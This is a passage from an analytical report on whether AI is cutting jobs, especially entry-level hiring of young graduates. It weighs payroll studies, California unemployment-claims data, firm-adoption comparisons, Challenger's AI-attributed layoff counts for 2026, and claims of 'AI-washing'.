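One interpretation is that students who were at school or university during the pandemic learned less, and employers noticed. That would reduce hiring in occupations that employ many graduates, which are also the ones most exposed to AI. Atkinson, an economist at the Dallas Fed, also cautions that education could explain the pattern. If so, the control removes an effect that AI didn't cause, and 9.1 points is the better estimate.

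The other interpretation is that AI weakens hiring by reducing demand for graduates. Language models are good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach. If companies hire fewer graduates because AI can write a first draft or look up a regulation, occupations with many graduates will do worse because of AI. Controlling for education would then remove part of the effect being measured, just as comparing only people with equally damaged lungs would hide part of smoking's effect on early death. In that case, 17.9 points is the better estimate.

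The payroll records can't show which interpretation is right, partly because they contain few good comparisons. Graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed quintile, so none is comparable to software development or accounting. The estimate with all three controls is therefore very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a gap of about 19 points to a small advantage for exposed occupations, a range that includes both no effect and the full original gap.

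Results are mixed when occupations are grouped by education level. Where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, young people's employment fell in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed, which a decline in the quality of graduates would not explain. Where more than 70% have a degree, young people's employment fell overall, and the decline differed little by exposure. This suggests that young graduates had problems unrelated to AI, though nearly all of these occupations are at least moderately exposed.

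### Trends that began before ChatGPT

Frank and colleagues calculated the risk of unemployment in each occupation from monthly records of people claiming unemployment benefits. This risk is normally much lower in occupations exposed to AI, such as computer work, than in less exposed ones, such as construction. The gap widened during the pandemic, when office workers could work from home, and began shrinking in early 2022. After ChatGPT's release, the risk in exposed occupations leveled off instead of rising faster.

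New graduates usually can't claim unemployment benefits, so the researchers also used 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles to study them. The classes of 2021 and 2022 got a smaller share of the jobs most exposed to AI than earlier classes had at the same point after graduation, and the decline began before ChatGPT came out. They also got a smaller share of well-paid jobs, which suggests a broader problem than AI.

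Some of their results are easier to reconcile with an effect of AI. Graduates who entered jobs exposed to AI used to earn more, and this premium shrank by about 70% after ChatGPT's release. But among graduates who started their first job after the release, those whose courses had covered more of the skills AI can imitate had slightly shorter job searches, which would be surprising if AI had made those skills worthless.

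The Stanford payroll records also show that part of the fall in young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI came before ChatGPT. Relative to the least exposed occupations, their employment in the most exposed ones rose by about 13 percentage points between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30 points by mid-2026. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom and were complete by November 2022. The other 17 points took employment below its 2018–19 relative level.

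The end of the pandemic boom is probably not the whole explanation. If it were, the decline should have stopped when employment returned to its old level, but it continued for more than three years. A different cause that began in 2022, such as higher interest rates or a lasting change in how companies train beginners, could also have pushed employment below its old level.

Frank and colleagues think their results and the Stanford ones are compatible, because the gap widened gradually rather than all at once in November 2022. The two studies also measure different people. Benefit claims come from workers who lost a job, whereas most of the shortfall among young workers comes from people companies never hired. So unemployment risk could level off in the benefit records while entry-level hiring kept getting worse.

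When the Stanford economists adjust for each firm's overall hiring, the decline becomes significant only in 2024. That leaves more time for AI to have had an effect, but it also means part of the unadjusted 19% shortfall probably has another cause.

### Why comparing companies does not settle the question

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares companies that use AI with companies that don't, using the résumés of 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm advertised for people to integrate generative AI into its work. Starting in 2023, junior employment fell at adopters relative to other firms.

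Comparing companies that adopt AI with those that don't comes closer to measuring AI's effect than occupational exposure scores do, but companies don't adopt AI at random. A company under pressure to cut costs may buy AI and stop hiring beginners at the same time, even if neither decision caused the other. In the Ramp and Revelio Labs study, fast growth could explain both the AI spending and the entry-level hiring, which would bias the result in the opposite direction. Frank and colleagues also point out that junior employment began to lag senior employment in mid-2022 in Hosseini and Lichtinger's overall figures.

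Deciding which companies have adopted AI is difficult too. A firm whose employees all use chatbots may never advertise an AI job, so it would count as a non-adopter. Companies may also stop hiring before they adopt AI because they expect it to improve, though an experiment that Frank and colleagues describe provides some evidence against this. Employers who saw evidence of what AI could do raised their estimates of how much office work it could automate, but did not change their hiring plans.

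Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't can mislead, even with perfect records of who uses it, because firms affect one another. Suppose two firms each employ 100 juniors. One adopts AI and cuts 20 of them, and the other hires all 20. The adopter now has a third fewer juniors than its rival, 80 against 120, though all 200 still have jobs. The comparison can also make AI look good for young workers, if the adopter uses it to take its rival's customers and the rival cuts junior jobs as a result.

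The most convincing test would be an experiment that covers whole local labor markets. A government could pay for AI tools and training at companies in randomly chosen towns, then track young people's employment there and in other towns for several years. Random selection would make the two groups of towns similar in interest rates, remote work and education. Counting everyone in a town would also include people who switched local employers, though not those who moved away.

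A cheaper alternative is to find an event that gave some companies AI earlier than others for reasons unrelated to hiring. For example, a software supplier might have added an AI assistant to one version of its product a year before another. Researchers would need to check that customers hadn't chosen their version with AI in mind. They would also need records linking each worker's age, occupation and employer to the employer's actual use of AI, which neither ADP's anonymous payroll data nor the government surveys provide.

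Either study would need a comparison group with little access to AI. Such a group is already hard to find because more than half of working-age Americans have used generative AI.

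## Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

From January to November 2026, US employers blamed AI for 142,393 of the job cuts they announced. These made up 21% of all announced cuts but equaled less than 1% of the country's layoffs over the same months. Unlike the official surveys, this count includes a reason for nearly every cut. But most of the reasons come from employers, who can benefit from naming AI or from not mentioning it.

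### How Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts job cuts

The figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago outplacement firm, which companies pay to help laid-off workers find jobs. Its totals go back to 1989, and it has tracked AI as a separate reason for layoffs since 2023. According to CME Group (2026), the count relies on state labor departments' data on mass layoffs. Federal law requires most employers with 100 or more workers to give notice before a mass layoff.

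Challenger puts each job cut in a single category, so the categories add up to the total. One category is for cuts with no stated reason. If a company cuts staff both because sales are weak and because it has bought AI software, Challenger counts the cuts under only one of those reasons.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026) describes how the firm classified two sets of job cuts. Visa announced a 7% reduction and linked it to an efficiency drive in which AI would reshape work, so Challenger counted those cuts under AI. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, eliminated 12 nursing positions after adopting new software. The nurses' union said AI was replacing its members, and hospital leaders called that misleading. Challenger put the 12 jobs under "Technological Update (possibly AI)".

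That category affects comparisons between years because it held 20,219 cuts in 2025 but only those 12 in the first seven months of 2026. AI-attributed cuts rose by 160% from the first 11 months of 2025 to the same months of 2026. The increase is about 90% if the "possibly AI" cuts are included in both years, assuming there were few after July 2026. Some of the growth may therefore come from companies naming AI openly where they used to hint at it.

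### The totals for 2026

Employers announced 692,510 job cuts through November, 41% fewer than the 1,170,821 a year earlier, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. The AI totals for November and the year come from Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). Subtracting Challenger's earlier running totals gives the figures for the other periods.

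| Period in 2026 | Announced cuts | Attributed to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to April | 300,749 | 49,135 | 16% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June and July | 79,278 | 24,999 | 32% |
| August to October | 140,156 | 8,688 | 6% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| Total | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

In the first 11 months of 2025, employers attributed 54,694 cuts to AI, or 5% of the total. 2025 was unusual because the Trump administration's campaign to shrink the federal workforce accounted for 293,753 cuts. Without those, AI's share would have been about 6%, and total cuts would have fallen 21% from 2025 to 2026 instead of 41%.

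Employers blamed AI for about 88,000 more job cuts than a year earlier. Cuts for all other reasons fell by about 270,000, even excluding federal cuts. These totals are consistent with AI causing new layoffs while other causes eased, and also with employers using AI to explain cuts they would once have blamed on restructuring.

The monthly figures swing too widely to show a trend. AI-attributed cuts fell to 1,265 in October, then rose to more than 16 times that number in November. A single large announcement can produce such a jump, while AI's abilities and its use by businesses change more slowly.

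### Procter & Gamble's plan

Procter & Gamble probably accounts for most of November's increase. The company is automating its supply chain and expects to have 20 to 30% fewer product-supply jobs by 2030, according to Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026). The affected units employ 52,000 people in 35 countries, according to trend's *Procter & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen* (2026, in German).

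The top of Procter & Gamble's range, 30% of 52,000 jobs, is 15,600. Announced cuts in Ohio, where the company has its headquarters, rose from 1,380 in November 2025 to 15,790 a year later. Challenger seems to have counted the top of the range in full, since it sometimes lists cuts at a company's headquarters and records multi-year plans at the announced figure. If it also attributed the cuts to AI, as its comments on consumer product makers suggest, Procter & Gamble accounts for about three quarters of November's AI total and 11% of the year's.

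Many of those workers live outside the United States, some are contractors, and most of the jobs should still exist in 2027. The jobs are also in manufacturing and logistics. Procter & Gamble named AI among its reasons, but Amodei's forecast was about office work, not factory automation.

Challenger's count can also overstate job losses because some of the people in it take early retirement and some companies never carry out the cuts they announce. But it leaves out jobs that companies eliminate in small batches and positions that they leave empty. If 100 of a bank's 1,000 clerks leave in a year and the bank replaces none of them, it has 100 fewer clerks without having announced any cuts. Leaving out these unfilled positions is a serious gap, because the decline in young workers' employment came mainly from reduced hiring.

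### AI-attributed cuts beside all layoffs

The official turnover survey counted about 1.6 million layoffs in both September and October. The table compares Challenger's monthly numbers with that figure.

| | Cuts per month | Share of 1.6 million layoffs |
|---|---|---|
| All announced cuts, 2026 average | 63,000 | 3.9% |
| AI-attributed cuts, 2026 average | 12,900 | 0.8% |
| AI-attributed cuts, May 2026 (the record) | 38,600 | 2.4% |

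Announced cuts are a small and unusual part of all layoffs, which also include restaurants letting staff go after the summer and managers firing people for poor work. AI's 21% share of announced cuts is therefore weak evidence of its share of all layoffs. If the same share applied to all layoffs, more than 300,000 people would be losing their jobs to AI every month.

Even if all 142,393 cuts had happened in the United States and left everyone affected unemployed, they would have raised the national unemployment rate by only 0.08 percentage points. If AI caused five times as many layoffs as employers acknowledge, it would account for an average of about 65,000 layoffs a month, or 4% of the total.

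A survey of laid-off workers roughly agrees with Challenger's data on the scale of AI-related layoffs. In a Gallup survey from the first quarter of 2026, 1% of laid-off workers named AI or automation as the main cause, according to Forkast. Gallup asked people who had lost all kinds of jobs, so its result is best compared with AI-attributed cuts as a share of all layoffs, which was about 0.6% that quarter. Challenger's AI share of about 13% covers only the job cuts it tracks.

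### Amazon and Block

Amazon has given different explanations for its layoffs at different times. In June 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told employees that the company would need fewer people for some jobs because of AI, as Gizmodo (2025) reported. After Amazon cut 14,000 corporate jobs that October, Jassy told investors that the reason wasn't really money or AI, at least for now, but the company's culture, meaning too many layers of management. Amazon announced another 16,000 cuts in January 2026, again mentioning layers and bureaucracy.

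Jassy's statements are compatible if he expected AI to reduce Amazon's staff later. But they give little support for counting these 30,000 jobs as losses to AI. Challenger apparently did not count Amazon's 16,000 January cuts that way, since it attributed only 7% of that month's 108,435 cuts, or about 7,600, to AI.

Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, attributed its layoffs to AI much more directly. It cut about 4,000 jobs, nearly half its staff, in February 2026. Founder Reports' *AI Layoffs by Company* (2026) gives the same number of job cuts. Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI tools allowed a much smaller team to do the work. However, Block had more than tripled its workforce between 2019 and 2023, and it had more employees after the cut than in 2019. A company correcting years of overhiring would have made a similar cut. Block's later results will be better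 evidence than its announcement, because if AI really does the work, Block should be able to keep growing without rehiring or sending the work to contractors.

### Why employers might exaggerate AI's role

Critics call it "AI-washing" when a company blames AI for cuts it would have made anyway. Investors tend to prefer a company that seems to be modernizing to one that hired too many people or is losing customers. George Denlinger of the staffing agency Robert Half said in CPA Practice Advisor's *Companies Are Warming Up to Saying AI is the Reason* that many technology companies expanded too much after the pandemic. He added that some talk about AI doing the jobs in the future, even though it is not the only reason for the layoffs.

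Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, told Fortune (2026) that when companies attribute layoffs to AI, their statements often turn out to describe work they expect AI to cover, not work it already does. He also recalled that share prices once rose on news of layoffs, until investors noticed that some companies weren't carrying them out.

Martha Gimbel of Yale's Budget Lab argued in Human Resources Director's *US firms accused of ‘AI‑washing’ job cuts* that the timing of layoffs attributed to AI is implausible, because a workforce doesn't adjust immediately to a new technology and ChatGPT was only three years old. Her objection is strongest for the cuts of 2023 to 2025. It is weaker for later cuts and for programming, where companies adopted AI early.

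### Why they might understate it

Employers also have reasons not to name AI as the cause of layoffs. Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, said that naming AI can win over investors but drive away current and future employees. He expects companies to become more careful as governments start to regulate the subject. A union can also use an employer's mention of AI against it. At Montefiore, a new contract would have required the hospital to meet with union leaders if AI was replacing workers. A company can avoid these problems by calling a layoff a restructuring, and the people who lose their jobs may never learn that AI was a reason.

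Some cuts are hard to classify even when the company is honest about them. In a statement quoted by CBS News (2026), Andy Challenger said that the money for the eliminated roles is going to AI whether or not AI replaces the jobs. A company that lays off 1,000 people to pay for data centers has cut jobs because of AI, but no AI system does their work. Such cuts should end when the spending slows, whereas Amodei's forecast is about AI becoming good enough to do the jobs.

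The claim that companies exaggerate AI's role in job cuts is better supported when they are describing future plans, as Procter & Gamble did. Companies may also understate AI's role, most plausibly when they never fill a position, since they don't have to explain that publicly.

### Benefit claims in California

Data on unemployment claims don't depend on the reasons employers give for layoffs. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses the state's records through May 2026. Applicants choose their previous occupation from a list, and the researchers matched those occupations to two measures of AI exposure. One, called β, estimates what AI could do, and the other is based on how people use Claude. The researchers classified the top quarter of scores as high exposure and the bottom quarter as low exposure.

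The researchers found no surge in claims from exposed occupations across the state. On the β measure, these occupations accounted for 27.8% of claims in 2017–19 and 30.3% in 2023–25, and their share had not risen by a statistically significant amount since before the pandemic. However, the number of claims from graduates rose.

| Month | Monthly claims by workers with a bachelor's degree in highly exposed occupations |
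|---|---|
| November 2022 | About 13,000 |
| July 2023 (peak) | More than 22,000 |
| May 2026 | About 16,000 |

These are three-month averages. The increase was larger and lasted longer than among graduates in less exposed occupations. Claims from highly exposed workers also rose by more than 50% in the San Francisco Bay Area and stayed high.

The peak came too early for AI to be the likely cause. In the first half of 2023, technology companies were laying off people they had hired during the pandemic. In the Bay Area, the average exposure of claimants began rising several months before ChatGPT's release. Hyman and colleagues accept that the initial rise probably reflects the aftermath of the pandemic, but they think this explains 2025 and 2026 less well. They say high interest rates could also have contributed, and they don't attribute the pattern to AI alone.

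The researchers tested whether layoffs attributed to AI show up in unemployment claims by looking at six large employers that had announced "AI-driven" layoffs between March 2024 and April 2025. Claims from these companies' workers held steady at around 100 a week, then jumped in the week of the layoffs, especially in occupations highly exposed to AI. About 58% of the affected workers filed within ten weeks. This shows that such layoffs can be detected quickly in claims records. The test can't show that AI caused the layoffs, because the researchers chose the companies partly based on statements by employers and the press.

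Monthly claims were about 3,000 higher in May 2026 than in November 2022. If 58% of laid-off graduates file, that means roughly 5,000 more layoffs a month. California has about a ninth of US jobs, so its proportional share of national layoffs would be around 175,000 a month. Even if AI caused the whole increase among these graduates, it would account for only about 3% of the state's layoffs.

### How layoffs can rise while fewer people leave

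The California results suggest more layoffs, but the payroll records behind the Stanford study show falling separations, including among young workers in exposed occupations. Both can be true because separations include people who quit. For example, if 200 of a company's 1,000 workers quit in one year and it lays off 60, it has 260 separations. If other jobs then become harder to find, and only 140 workers quit the next year while the company lays off 90, separations fall to 230 even though layoffs have risen by half.

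The two sources also cover different people. The separation figures most relevant to entry-level work are for ages 22 to 25, and many people that young haven't worked long enough to qualify for benefits. Hyman and colleagues found no disproportionate rise in claims among younger workers, but their evidence concerns graduates who already had established jobs.

Unemployment claims can rise without additional layoffs. Many people who lose a job never apply for benefits because they quickly find another one. If hiring slows, more of them need the money and apply. Claims also grow if more graduates work in exposed occupations, even when each person's risk of losing a job stays the same.

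### What employers report in surveys

Companies have less reason to impress investors when they answer a confidential survey. Over the winter of 2023–24, the Census Bureau asked American businesses about AI and their workforce. About 27% of the firms that used AI said it did tasks their workers had previously done, but only about 5% said it had raised or lowered their headcount. When the New York Fed surveyed companies in its region in August 2025, 1% of service firms reported laying people off because of AI in the previous six months.

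These answers fit the four-country survey of executives, in which most firms reported no effect on employment. All three surveys predate the stronger models of 2026. Surveys that count every firm equally can also miss job losses at a few very large employers, which account for most of the announcements in Challenger's count.
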